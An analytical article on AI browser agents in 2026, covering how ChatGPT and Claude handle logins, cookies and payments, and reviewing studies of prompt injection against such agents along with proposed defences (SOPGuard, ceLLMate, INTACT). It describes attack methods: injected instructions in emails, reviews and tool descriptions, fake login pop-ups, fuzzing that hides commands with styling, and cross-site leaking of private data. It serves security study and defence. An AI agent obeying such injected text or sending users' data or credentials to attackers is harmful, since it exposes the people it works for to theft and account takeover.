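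In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a real malicious extension that used AI-related branding and requested the same kind of control over network traffic as BragJack. It sent searches through a web address that imitated Perplexity's and passed on every character the user typed in the address bar. It did not try to control an agent. Microsoft notes that Google's rules may forbid extensions that combine a change of search engine with other powerful permissions, because each extension is supposed to have a single purpose. That rule might not exclude a BragJack extension, which could present itself as an ad blocker and request only the permissions ad blockers need.

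## July to November 2026: Atlas closes and its successors handle sign-in

OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about 30 days to save their bookmarks and move to another browser. OpenAI said it was building on lessons from Atlas and promised that the replacements would support several tabs, downloads and signing in to accounts.

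OpenAI gave confusing advice about cookies. It said Atlas would offer ways to export them, but also that users couldn't import active sessions into another browser. Signing in again is a nuisance, but it is safer than keeping an exported cookie file.

Two new browsers took over most of Atlas's work. One is built into the ChatGPT desktop app. The other, called the cloud browser, runs on a remote computer and belongs to ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks. OpenAI recommends its Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing accounts in Chrome.

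### Most of the Atlas limits did not carry over

The table compares what OpenAI has said about each browser. Where it says "not stated", OpenAI's help page doesn't settle the question.

| Kind of access | Atlas agent, October 2025 | Built-in browser | Cloud browser, July 2026 | Cloud browser, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved passwords | Cannot use them | The browser manages passwords; the agent's access is not stated | Cannot use password managers | The user signs in through a form hidden from the model |
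| Autofill data | Cannot use it | The browser has autofill; the agent's access is not stated | Cannot use it | Not stated |
| Sessions | The user's own, except in logged-out mode | Separate from the user's other browsers | No signed-in sites | Separate from the user's browser, and kept for later tasks |
| Downloads | Cannot download files | The agent can start downloads | Not stated | Not stated |
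| Extensions | Cannot install them | The browser supports them; whether the agent can install them is not stated | Not stated | Does not use those in the user's browser |

OpenAI reversed the limit on downloads. ChatGPT can now start a download in the built-in browser, and OpenAI says it "may ask before saving a file". An injected instruction like the one in Guardio's captcha test could therefore once again lead ChatGPT to save a file to the user's disk, unless ChatGPT asked first and the user refused.

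The Atlas agent also couldn't use other apps on the computer. In the desktop app, a plugin called Computer Use lets ChatGPT operate programs the user allows. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that the user has to install the plugin and, on a Mac, let it record the screen and control other apps. Without the plugin, roughly the same limit still applies.

OpenAI added another plugin on 20 August that can search the user's iMessages and text messages on a Mac, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). ChatGPT asks by default before it sends a message. But many websites text a code to confirm a login, and an agent can get the code just by reading the message.

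### Who can use the passwords in the built-in browser

In May 2026, the desktop app's browser was mainly a tool for programmers. OpenAI's *In-app browser* ruled out sign-in, cookies and extensions, and told users not to paste secrets into web pages. OpenAI has since reversed this as well, and its *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists autofill, password management and extensions among the features.

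The user can use these features, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent can. It writes that ChatGPT can "wait while you sign in" and tells users to enter credentials in the browser, never in the chat. This suggests that OpenAI expects users to sign in themselves. OpenAI also doesn't mention any tool that would let the agent open the saved passwords.

The agent might still be able to read a password once it is in a form, because the user and ChatGPT work on the same page. In May, OpenAI let the agent run JavaScript that inspects a page without changing it, and such a script could read a masked password field. This possibility is realistic because Roesner and Kohlbrenner had already found that Atlas's agent could read a masked password. OpenAI may have removed the agent's ability to run these scripts, or blocked it on login forms, when it added password management, but its help page mentions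 neither.

The agent might also be able to click on a login field and have the browser fill it in. OpenAI explicitly ruled this out for Atlas by banning the use of autofill data, but it has published no equivalent promise for the built-in browser.

### Websites can give the agent tools

On 31 August, OpenAI began letting websites offer their own tools to the agent in the built-in browser. ChatGPT can use such a tool to update a shopping cart or edit a document without finding and clicking the right buttons. The tools use WebMCP, a proposed web standard, and work in the user's signed-in session.

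Site tools give attackers a new place to put instructions, because a hostile website can supply its own tool descriptions. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, tool descriptions were the more effective route for injected instructions.

OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* acknowledges new risks of prompt injection and data theft, and describes several protections. ChatGPT can't use tools that come only from embedded content, so an advertisement can't supply one. A tool also works only on the page that provides it. Both rules should be easy to enforce in code.

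Before each use of a tool, ChatGPT also reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive. It asks the user to confirm before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. OpenAI says instructions from a website "cannot authorize" ChatGPT to share information, but doesn't say whether code enforces this. If it is a rule the model has learned, it could fail in the same way as other model guardrails.

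### The cloud browser starts to accept logins

The cloud browser launched in July with stricter limits than Atlas and worked only on public pages. According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it could not accept login details from the user, get them from a password manager, use autofill or pay for anything. When a website required any of these, the task stopped.

The agent could still have private information to leak. OpenAI suggested tracking a package by combining details from a connected email account with a public tracking page. The browser wasn't signed in to the mail site, but the model could receive information from the user's email through the connection. A hostile tracking page might be written to extract more of that information than the tracking number.

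OpenAI had described the limits as applying "at launch", and on 25 August it removed the ban on signing in. At first, the feature was available to Plus and Pro subscribers. It works as a hidden sign-in. By November, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described a process like this:

1. The user gives ChatGPT a task, such as comparing the plans available in their electricity account. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before it opens a new website.
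2. The agent reaches the login page and pauses.
3. A second model reviews the request and checks where the login details would go, looking for signs of phishing or deception.
4. ChatGPT shows the user a secure form, along with the website's address and a preview of its login page. The user can also inspect the live website.
5. The user enters the username and password, and a security code if the site requires one.
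6. The form sends these details directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model can't see the username or password and that ChatGPT doesn't store them.
7. The website accepts the login, and the agent continues the task in the signed-in account.
8. The remote browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user deletes the site's data.

Steps 5 and 6 protect the password better than Browser Use's placeholders did in 2025, because the model has no placeholder to send to the wrong site and the user can see the destination before typing.

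OpenAI doesn't explain how it keeps the password from the model after the remote browser receives it. The password presumably has to go into the website's login form, where an agent that reads the DOM might find it. Having the password there would do little harm if OpenAI keeps the agent paused until the site accepts the login. A rejected login is riskier, because some sites show the form again with part of it still filled in.

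### Sign-in in practice

The day after the release, MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reported that the reviewer couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. On an iPhone, the form appeared for a site with a simple login, and the agent then answered questions about the account. Apple's affiliate dashboard required a captcha, so the reviewer had to take control of the remote browser and solve it. After signing in to both sites on the phone, the reviewer could also use them through ChatGPT on the Mac.

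It is unclear how well OpenAI protects a password that the user types after taking control. On the November help page, OpenAI promises only that the model can't see credentials entered through the secure form. An earlier product, ChatGPT agent, relied on users taking control to sign in, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that the company captured no screenshots while they did so. The cloud browser may work the same way, but OpenAI doesn't repeat the promise on its help page.

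Users can also fill the form from a password manager. They choose which manager to use in a window, according to a PCMag article reproduced in APH Networks' *ChatGPT Work Now Logs Into Other Websites, Completes More Tasks Itself*. Password managers usually check that a login belongs to the site, but that check may not work here because the user fills in a form in ChatGPT, which passes the details to a browser on another computer. OpenAI doesn't say whether the password manager receives the website's address. Without the address, the user may have to choose the login by hand, and the manager can't warn them that the site is the wrong one.

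### Other kinds of hidden sign-in

1Password had released Secure Agentic Autofill, a sign-in feature for AI agents, almost a year earlier. AIChief's *1Password introduces autofill to secure AI agent logins* (2025) describes it as a way to stop agents from retaining passwords. When an agent needs to sign in, 1Password asks a person to approve the login, then enters the credentials directly into the browser, so the model never sees them. Peters, in *1Password says it can fix login security for AI browser agents*, also describes the danger as an AI that may retain passwords.

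Even if a model forgets a password after a few seconds, it can send the password to an attacker in that time if a web page contains instructions to do so. Keeping the password from the model prevents it from either retaining the password or sending it.

Secure Agentic Autofill was in early access through Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for AI agents. It didn't protect people who used 1Password's ordinary extension with Comet, as Zenity's report on the vault attack showed less than a month later. 1Password brought hidden sign-in to Claude in July 2026.

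On 29 September, OpenAI introduced dots, personal agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that dots sign in to websites with saved passwords without exposing the passwords to the model. Google takes the same approach in Chrome, but less than a year earlier OpenAI had barred an agent from using saved passwords.

Saved passwords may also remove one of the cloud browser's protections. The secure form requires the user to be present when the agent signs in, which gives them a chance to notice a strange address. With a saved password, the agent might be able to sign in while the user is asleep. Dots can also research in the background without an assigned task, but OpenAI says they can't control the browser or send messages in that mode. A deceived dot should therefore be unable to sign in anywhere until it has a task.

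Payment cards got similar treatment in November. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, introduces ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI was gradually rolling out to adult Pro subscribers in the United States. The user saves a card once, then checks the shop, items and total before each purchase and approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. The shop receives a substitute for the card number, and neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one.

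| Method | The user's part | Route of the secret | What the model is not supposed to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Takes control and types the login | Straight into the remote browser | Screenshots while the user types |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Enters the login in a secure form | From the form to the remote browser | Username and password |
| 1Password Secure Agentic Autofill | Approves the login | From 1Password into the browser | The login |
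| OpenAI's dots | Saves the password; later approval is unclear | From saved passwords to the website | The password |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Approves each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan | A substitute goes to the shop | The real card details |

The Wallet would have helped at Guardio's fake Walmart shop, where Comet entered the user's saved card details. The shop would have received only the substitute, and the agent couldn't have approved the payment. A user who believed the shop was real could still have approved the payment and lost the price of the watch. OpenAI doesn't say whether the substitute works only once or only at one shop, which would determine what a dishonest shop could do with it later.

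A payment approval covers one purchase for a stated amount, but a login opens the whole account, often for weeks, so hiding the password solves less of the problem than hiding the card number does.

### The session stays open

Suppose a user signs in to their webmail through the secure form so that ChatGPT can find an invoice, and an injected instruction in one of the emails takes over the agent. The agent never received the password, so it can't reveal it, and the attacker can't try it on the user's other accounts or use it to sign in again after the session ends. If the mail site asks for the password again before changing an important setting, the agent has to stop or ask the user, who may become suspicious.

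But the attacker can still have the agent read the mail. The agent could also request a password reset at another site and read the reset email, so the user could lose accounts whose passwords they never gave to ChatGPT. The secure form doesn't help at this stage because the agent is using a session the user opened deliberately.

Steffen Zahn made this argument in Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* the day after the release. Zahn also pointed out that the session cookie makes a second factor unnecessary, and that it now sits on a remote computer that keeps working when the user's laptop is off. Researchers had demonstrated attacks on several AI browsers that August. The cloud browser was not among them, so there is no public evidence of how well it resists such attacks.

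The cloud browser is still safer than Atlas was in one respect, because it doesn't use the sessions, saved passwords or history in the user's own browser. A deceived agent can reach only the accounts that the user has signed in to for it, and a local file address would lead to the remote computer's disk. This is much like Atlas's logged-out mode with approved sign-ins. But signed-in accounts accumulate, as Shapira and colleagues had observed with Operator. A user who signs in to a different account for each of ten tasks will have all ten open by the last task, unless some sessions have expired.

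ChatGPT's permission settings don't separate these tasks. By default, the agent asks the user before opening a new website. If the user signed in to the electricity account on Monday and asks the agent to find a restaurant on Thursday, the electricity site is no longer new. An instruction injected into a restaurant review might then get the agent to open the account without asking again. Chrome's planned lists of permitted sites would be better suited to preventing this because they apply to a single session.

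The default setting could make it harder to send the stolen data out, because ChatGPT would ask the user before the agent opened an unfamiliar site such as the attacker's server. Under "Auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address itself and asks only if it seems unsafe. Under "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against, there is no check on the address. Even under the default setting, an attacker could avoid the question by having the agent put the data in a form on the restaurant's site, which the user has already approved. OpenAI says ChatGPT asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment, but submitting an enquiry might not count as one.

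Users can limit the damage by deleting a site's data in the cloud browser's settings after each task, which signs the agent out. They then have to log in again for the next task, and OpenAI leaves it to them to remember to delete the data.

Websites could also limit what agents do. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so that websites can verify they come from ChatGPT. A bank that recognises the agent could let it read a balance but refuse a transfer, even if an injected instruction had persuaded the agent to attempt one. OpenAI mainly presents the signature as a way for sites to let the agent in. When an agent works in the user's own browser, the site may have no reliable way to tell the agent from the user.

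### Claude Cowork copies sessions from another browser

Claude Cowork, the part of Claude that carries out longer tasks, also has a separate browser in the Claude Desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, this browser doesn't use the accounts in the user's own browser unless the user chooses to copy them over.

The first time the browser opens, it offers to import cookies. On macOS and Linux, users can import them from Firefox, Chrome and several related browsers, but on Windows only from Firefox. Users can choose which sites to include, but every site starts selected, so a user who clicks straight through gives Claude the cookies for all of them. Anthropic lists banking, email and sign-in providers first and labels them, which makes the riskiest choices easy to see. A sign-in provider such as Google is risky because one session there can open accounts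 at many other sites.

Anthropic tells users that Claude doesn't see their "saved logins" unless they import them. The import copies cookies, not passwords, which gives Claude signed-in sessions in which the user has already completed any second identity check. The import can open dozens of sites at once, whereas a hidden sign-in prompts the user separately for each site.

Users can also sign in directly in the new browser. Anthropic doesn't describe a secure form for this, or say whether Claude can read a password while the user types it. The browser has the same capabilities as Claude in Chrome, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude for Chrome could read masked passwords. Claude stays signed in for later Cowork tasks on the same computer, and Anthropic advises users to be careful about which sites they sign in to.

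Anthropic applies the same safeguards as in Claude in Chrome. Claude asks permission before it first acts on a site, Anthropic blocks high-risk sites, and safety checks compare each action with the user's request. If code enforces the block, it should hold even when the model has been deceived. The block would also make imported bank cookies useless to the agent, since Anthropic's guidance for the Chrome extension lists banks among the blocked sites.

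Despite these safeguards, Anthropic strongly advises against using either browser for financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data. That advice is hard to reconcile with an import list that selects bank and email accounts by default. Almost every inbox contains other people's personal data, so anyone following the advice strictly would have to deselect their email as well as their bank accounts.

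### LoginTrap and the unnecessary login

A hidden sign-in protects the password only if it goes to the right site. In August, *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a web page could persuade an agent to log in when its task didn't require it.

The researchers copied 80 web pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service sites. They gave each copy a pop-up with a login button, a close button and a message that made logging in seem necessary. The login button led to a fake login page that matched the site's subject.

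GPT-4o wrote a message for each page without knowing what the user would ask for. Two test models, one of which had been reminded to avoid suspicious instructions, then predicted whether an agent would go to the login button. If either predicted that it wouldn't, the program revised the message and tried again. The researchers then gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks on the copied pages, such as finding or comparing information, and allowed at most five steps for each.

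Browser Use agents running on four different models clicked the fake login button in 93% of tasks on average. In 86%, they also entered private information on the fake page. When the researchers tried each page up to nine times, every page worked at least once against every model.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 completed the form most consistently once they had clicked. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 more often stopped partway or returned to the original task. Guo and colleagues conclude that being good at finishing tasks can make an agent more vulnerable here, because it treats the login as one more step.

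The researchers also ran GPT-4o in three agent programs, Browser Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern. The average success rate was 79%. Depending on the program, the agents clicked the button in 84–94% of tasks and entered the information in 68–89%. The researchers concluded that extra instructions and supervision of the agent's actions reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them, though they published no rates for these defences.

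These figures can't be applied directly to ChatGPT or Claude. The agents were open-source programs, and some of the models were more than a year old. Every task took the agent to a copied page, so the study doesn't measure how often an agent would find one by itself. The researchers also put made-up private details in the agent's instructions, so the model already had them and could type them into any form.

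With a hidden sign-in, the model would have no password to type, so the 86% rate has little bearing on it. The 93% rate is more relevant because a deceived agent could still go to the fake login page and ask the user to sign in there. The user would then face an ordinary phishing attack, except that the request would come from their own assistant, as it did when Comet presented Guardio's fake Wells Fargo page.

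The cloud browser has three defences against this. Under the default permission setting, ChatGPT should ask before opening the copied page because its address would be unfamiliar. The review model then checks the login request for signs of phishing, and the user sees the address before typing. All three depend on a model or a person detecting the fake. A password manager that compares the address with the saved login would be more reliable, because the page's appearance wouldn't affect the comparison. Approval in 1Password could offer this protection if 1Password also makes that comparison for agents.

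Checking the address doesn't help if the login page is genuine. An attacker could inject text into a restaurant's site claiming that a booking requires the user's Google account, and the agent could open Google's real login page. The review model would find no phishing, the password manager would find a match, and the user might sign in. The attacker could then target the open Google session with injected instructions, in this task and later ones.

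Guo and colleagues recommend that defences also check whether the user's task needs a login at all. OpenAI says its review model looks for phishing and deception, but doesn't say whether it checks this. Chrome's critic compares actions with the user's goal, so it might catch an unnecessary login. In the cloud browser, the user may have to notice at the secure form that a task such as booking a restaurant shouldn't need their Google account.

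## 2025 to autumn 2026: how often injected instructions succeed, and defences outside the model

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an agent did what an attacker wanted. Anthropic published such rates with its first preview of Claude for Chrome in August 2025. OpenAI and Google published none that December, when they described the automated attackers they used against Atlas and Chrome. Independent tests matter because makers choose which attacks to run against their own products, but the results of independent tests range from under 1% to 100%.

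Much of that range comes from differences between the tests. Some attackers had one try with a fixed text, while others could revise the text after each failure. Some researchers counted a click on a planted link as a success, and others counted only cases where the agent published the user's private data.

### What a 1% rate means

Suppose an agent obeys injected instructions in 1% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts and over 99% after 500.

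Attackers in public competitions have had similar success rates. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions, including the entries from two competitions, LLMail-Inject and the SaTML CTF. Only about 2% of the distinct competition entries achieved their objective.

The 63% figure can be too high or too low because real attempts are not independent. If an agent reliably resists a particular text, sending it 100 times doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure can do much better, as Zenity did with its calendar invitation. But a maker that notices early attempts can block the technique before the attacker has perfected it.

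The number of users matters too. If a hostile product review reaches 10,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect about 100 victims.

### An attacker that learns from its failures

In October 2025, Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, tested how quickly an attacker could improve. Fuzzing is a way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Cohen's program worked in a loop:

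1. It started from a collection of known attack pages, or had a language model write a new one.
2. It opened the page in a real browser and triggered the AI assistant, for example by clicking "Summarize this page".
3. It watched whether the assistant clicked a planted link or button that it had no legitimate reason to use.
4. It passed the result back to the language model, which wrote a new version of the page.

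All the browsers and extensions that Cohen tested blocked the simple attacks in the starting collection. By the tenth round of revision, even the best-performing products failed in 58–74% of cases. The model revising the attacks had learned to phrase commands as accessibility advice, hide them with page styling, or split them across several parts of the page. It usually got past keyword filters in three to five rounds.

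These products would therefore have scored perfectly on a test with a fixed list of attacks. The planted link also makes the results easy to check, because nobody has to judge whether the assistant's answer sounds compromised. But clicking a link is a much smaller failure than sending out the contents of an inbox, and Cohen describes the results as preliminary.

One of Cohen's formulas is hard to reconcile with the headline result of 58–74%. It gives the chance of evasion after *i* rounds as 1 − e^(−0.23*i*) when an advanced model writes the attacks, which is 90% after ten rounds. The formula may describe a different set of products or attacks, but it can't safely be used to predict how a particular browser would perform.

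Success also depended on the feature attacked. Attacks worked 73% of the time on page summaries and 71% on answering questions about a page. Cohen attributes these rates partly to the assistant reading everything on the page, including hidden text. Brave's attack on Comet also began with a summary, which users may consider one of the safest things to ask for. Cohen reports that 43% of the summarising agents could be made to include session data in their summaries. Those summaries go to the user, so the attacker would still need a way to get the data out.

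### Private data carried from one site to another

The June 2026 paper *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* reports the largest independent test of whether agents leak data between sites. It describes attacks on five agents: Atlas, Comet, the open-source browser BrowserOS, and two older research programs, VisualWebArena and SeeAct.

The attack exploits the agent's memory of the current conversation. Suppose a user asks the agent to check a booking in an airline account, then to reply to a comment on Reddit. The comment contains injected instructions to include the booking details, which are still in the conversation, and the agent posts them in its reply. The attacker doesn't need to make the agent open the airline's site, because the agent has already read it for the user. Chrome's planned lists of permitted sites might allow this transfer if the user's task had put both sites on the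 lists.

The researchers created fake pages for ten kinds of private site, including banks, email, insurers and pharmacies, and for five places where an agent might publish: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Pairing each private site with each publishing site gave 50 combinations. They ran each combination 100 times on the open-source agents, but only three times on Atlas and Comet, which they had to operate by hand.

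Three runs are too few to show whether Atlas protects bank details better than calendar entries, but the totals are more informative. The published results add up to 99 successful attacks in 150 runs on Atlas, or 66%. Success rates were similar on Comet with each of the three models the researchers tried: 61% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 67% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between the two with GPT-5.4.

The destination made a large difference. On Atlas, the attack succeeded in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms but only 12 of 30 on GitHub. The attacker could write the whole Google form, where a request for personal information looks normal. On GitHub, the attacker could only post an issue or comment, and a reply containing someone's medical history would look out of place.

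These rates may understate the danger for two reasons. The researchers counted a run as a success only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so a partial leak counted as a failure. They also tested Atlas and Comet only with handwritten injections. On the open-source agents, they tried a stronger attack in which one model wrote many versions of the injection while another scored them and explained why they failed. For BrowserOS running on GPT-5.4, this raised the success rate for leaking insurance data to Reddit from 7% to 53%.

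The setting also favoured the attacker, because in every run the agent had just handled the private data and the user had asked it to write something on the hostile page. Most browsing doesn't combine the two, so a user's chance of losing data in an ordinary session would be much lower than 66%.

BrowserOS could also leak data without an attacker. The researchers put a private page in a frame inside another site's page, then asked the agent to summarise everything and write the summary into a text box. The agent copied private data from the frame in every run. The researchers saw no leaks when the user instead visited the two sites one after the other and neither page contained an injection.

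### What researchers have found on the real web

These tests show what can happen when an agent opens a hostile page, but not how often that occurs. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. They then checked the matches to exclude tutorials, news stories and other pages that only discussed prompt injection.

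The sample contained 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. These pages belonged to only 285 of the sample's 24.8 million hosts. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

Few of these injections resembled the attacks in this field's demonstrations. The researchers sorted them by apparent aim, and some had more than one:

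| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from using personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

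Of the 13 injections aimed at stealing data, only four were for secrets such as credentials, and the other nine were for the model's system prompt. The most common injection of any kind was an instruction to return random numbers.

Many of the people who wrote these instructions were defending their sites against AI programs. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that other people had supplied to a site, such as job adverts. Comments and other posts by visitors, the route Brave used against Comet, accounted for less than 2%.

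About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. A crawler may read them, but an agent that works from a screenshot or the DOM normally wouldn't, so the total is a poor estimate of how many injections a browser agent could encounter.

In 99% of cases, the injected text simply told the model to abandon its task and do something else, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases. Khodayari and colleagues tested such text in 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise web pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to 0.2–1.1%.

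The search could miss the most dangerous injections, however. Hossen's note about an overdue access review led agents to grant access to an account, but it contained no phrase about ignoring instructions, so a search for such phrases would probably not find it. The archive also contains public web pages but not private emails, calendar invitations or direct messages, which were used in several of the most serious attacks on browser agents.

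Some evidence suggests that malicious injections are becoming more common. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google measured a 32% increase on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. That percentage doesn't show how many there were to begin with, and three months is a short period. Iqbal cites a March 2026 report by Unit 42 that found injections on live websites aimed at agents.

### Which rates can be compared

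These results should not be combined into one estimate of how vulnerable browser agents are. The table includes Iqbal's October 2026 test, which is part of a proposed defence.

| Test | How the attacker worked | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, October 2025 | A model rewrote the page after each failure | The agent clicked a planted link or button | 58–74% by the tenth round, for the best products |
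| Khodayari and colleagues, April 2026 | Injections of the kinds found on real sites | The model obeyed while summarising | 0.2–8%, depending on model and page format |
| *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, June 2026 | Handwritten text, three runs per combination | Atlas wrote exact private data on another site | 66% |
| Iqbal, October 2026 | One attack per page, on a model told to obey it | The model planned a step the attacker wanted | 73% |

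Iqbal told the model to follow injected instructions so that he could study what happens after an agent has been deceived. His 73% rate therefore does not measure how often the model would obey an attacker without that order.

Testing each attack only once can also mislead. Iqbal took 20 of the 294 attacks that the model had not followed and ran each twice more. The model followed 18 of them at least once, so most of its apparent resistance had been chance.

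Comparisons are more reliable within one study, where researchers can change the defence and keep the attacks the same. Even then, a defence that does well may not work against other kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis sorted attacks by how they mislead the model, such as imitating a trusted source, giving a reason to comply, or inventing a fictional situation. They found that widely used tests of agents cover only some of these methods, and that competitors in LLMail-Inject favoured methods that the tests underrepresent.

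### Why detecting hostile pages isn't enough

One defence is to check each page for injected instructions before the agent acts on it. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* tests five such detectors on 100 hostile pages and 100 clean pages for each of five destination sites. None of the detectors had both few misses and few false alarms.

WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but flagged 6–44% of the clean ones, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed 41–64% of the hostile pages. DataSentinel flagged nothing on X or Discord, so it raised no false alarms there but missed every attack.

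False alarms matter more when real attacks are rare. If eight pages in a million contain an injection and a detector wrongly flags 6% of clean pages, it will raise more than 7,000 false alarms for each real injection. An agent that stopped at every alarm would be unusable. The actual ratio would depend on which sites people visit, since attackers would concentrate on sites that agents are likely to read.

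Researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit the harm when a model follows an injected instruction. One recent design restricts where data can go, another restricts which requests the browser can send, and a third restricts what each part of a page can make the agent do.

### Tracking where data came from

The June 2026 researchers built a defence called SOPGuard into BrowserOS. It extends the same-origin policy to the agent by keeping a record of where each piece of information came from:

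1. When the agent reads a page, code labels the text with that page's origin.
2. When the agent writes a summary or works something out from several pages, the result inherits the labels of the information it used.
3. When the agent tries to type something into a page, code compares the labels on the text with the page's origin.
4. If any label differs, the browser pauses and asks the user whether to allow the transfer.

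In the airline example, the booking details would carry the airline's label. The browser would stop the agent from typing them into Reddit, however persuasive the injected text was.

Trail of Bits had proposed a stricter rule that barred an agent from making further requests once it had read two sites. SOPGuard labels each piece of data separately, so an agent can read one site and then fill in an unrelated form on another without interruption. The researchers found that a simpler method, which put the label of every visited site on everything the agent wrote, labelled data much less accurately and would have caused many unnecessary warnings.

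Without SOPGuard, BrowserOS leaked data in from a few per cent to all of the runs, depending on the model, the sites and the attack. With SOPGuard, the rate fell to zero in the original tests. That result depends on users reading the warnings, because the researchers don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approved it.

The defence had little effect on the agent's ordinary work. With GPT-5.4, the score on Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, fell from 0.328 to 0.324, a difference small enough to be chance. Tasks on all the test sets took 2–6% longer. The scores don't measure how annoying the warnings would be, and the extra calls to the model cost money.

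The main weakness is in the second step, where a language model decides which earlier information went into a new piece of text. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 did this accurately even with data from ten sites, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less reliable. If the model leaves out the airline's label, the code that checks the transfer won't detect that the text includes the airline's data.

An attacker can try to cause that mistake. The researchers wrote injections that told the model to treat the hostile page as the only source of the text. Handwritten versions hardly helped the attacker, and automatically improved ones raised the success rate only slightly and took many more attempts. SOPGuard is therefore much harder to deceive than an unprotected agent, but it isn't purely a hard limit.

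The researchers describe SOPGuard's check as running when the agent types into a page. Zenity's and Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet sent data out by opening a web address that contained it, so a browser would need to apply the same check to addresses to stop them. Like Trail of Bits' rule, SOPGuard does not stop attacks that stay within one site.

### Limiting which requests the browser sends

*ceLLMate* (2025) presents a different design, a sandbox for browser agents that controls their actions through the requests the browser sends to websites. In this design, the browser enforces the rules outside the model.

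A click is hard to judge by itself because the browser may have only its position on the screen, and a click there could open a menu or transfer money. The request that follows is more informative because it has to specify the action for the website. ceLLMate uses an "agent sitemap", which describes what the requests on a site mean, and a policy that lists what the current task permits.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fill a shopping cart but not to buy anything. The shop's sitemap identifies one kind of request as adding an item and another as placing an order. The policy allows only the first, so if malicious instructions in a review cause the agent to press "Buy now", the browser blocks the order. This works whether the agent uses screenshots or the DOM, because the rule doesn't depend on how the agent chose the button.

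This resembles the check in Hossen's test, but it runs in the browser, so the website doesn't have to enforce it. According to *ceLLMate*, a version built for Chrome can block whole classes of injection attack with negligible overhead. That claim describes the range of attacks the policies can cover. It doesn't include a measured drop in success rate on a common set of attacks, or show how many legitimate tasks a policy would interrupt.

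ceLLMate's design needs someone to write the sitemap. Iqbal says it assumes that each website publishes one, and objects that sites don't currently provide this kind of information. Websites have been slow to adopt other security measures that require their cooperation, so an agent could be well protected at a few large sites and unprotected elsewhere. Iqbal also argues that nobody can fully describe a page in advance, because scripts from other companies keep changing it. This objection is weaker against ceLLMate, since a shop's request for placing an order probably changes less often than the advertisements on the page.

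The design also needs a policy that fits the task. The researchers had language models choose one based on the user's request, and report that current models did so with high accuracy. An attacker can't influence the choice if the model makes it before reading any hostile page. But a policy has to allow whatever the task requires, so it might not have stopped the unwanted resignation letter in OpenAI's example.

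### Judging an action by what the page element can do

Iqbal's design, INTACT, uses information the browser already has about each element of a page, such as a heading, link or text box, so websites don't need to publish anything. In an ordinary browser, a heading can't send a request or submit a form, whatever it says. But an agent can follow an instruction in a heading and press a button elsewhere on the page. INTACT is meant to restore the original limit.

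It first records who created each element. A browser normally treats everything in a page's main document as the site's own, even if an advertiser's script put it there. Iqbal examined 1,270 real pages in September 2026 and found that this method missed 58.7% of the elements that other companies had created or changed. Chrome hides frames from unrelated sites, but Iqbal says an advertisement written directly into the main page would pass that check.

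INTACT then shows the model one element at a time. Suppose a user wants to search a shop for paper towels. The model sees the search box and decides to type "paper towels". When it reaches the next button, it sees the user's request, that button, and a short record that it has just typed into a box in the same form, which is enough for it to click "Search". It never sees the text of an advertisement while making that decision, so instructions in the advertisement can't lead it to press something else.

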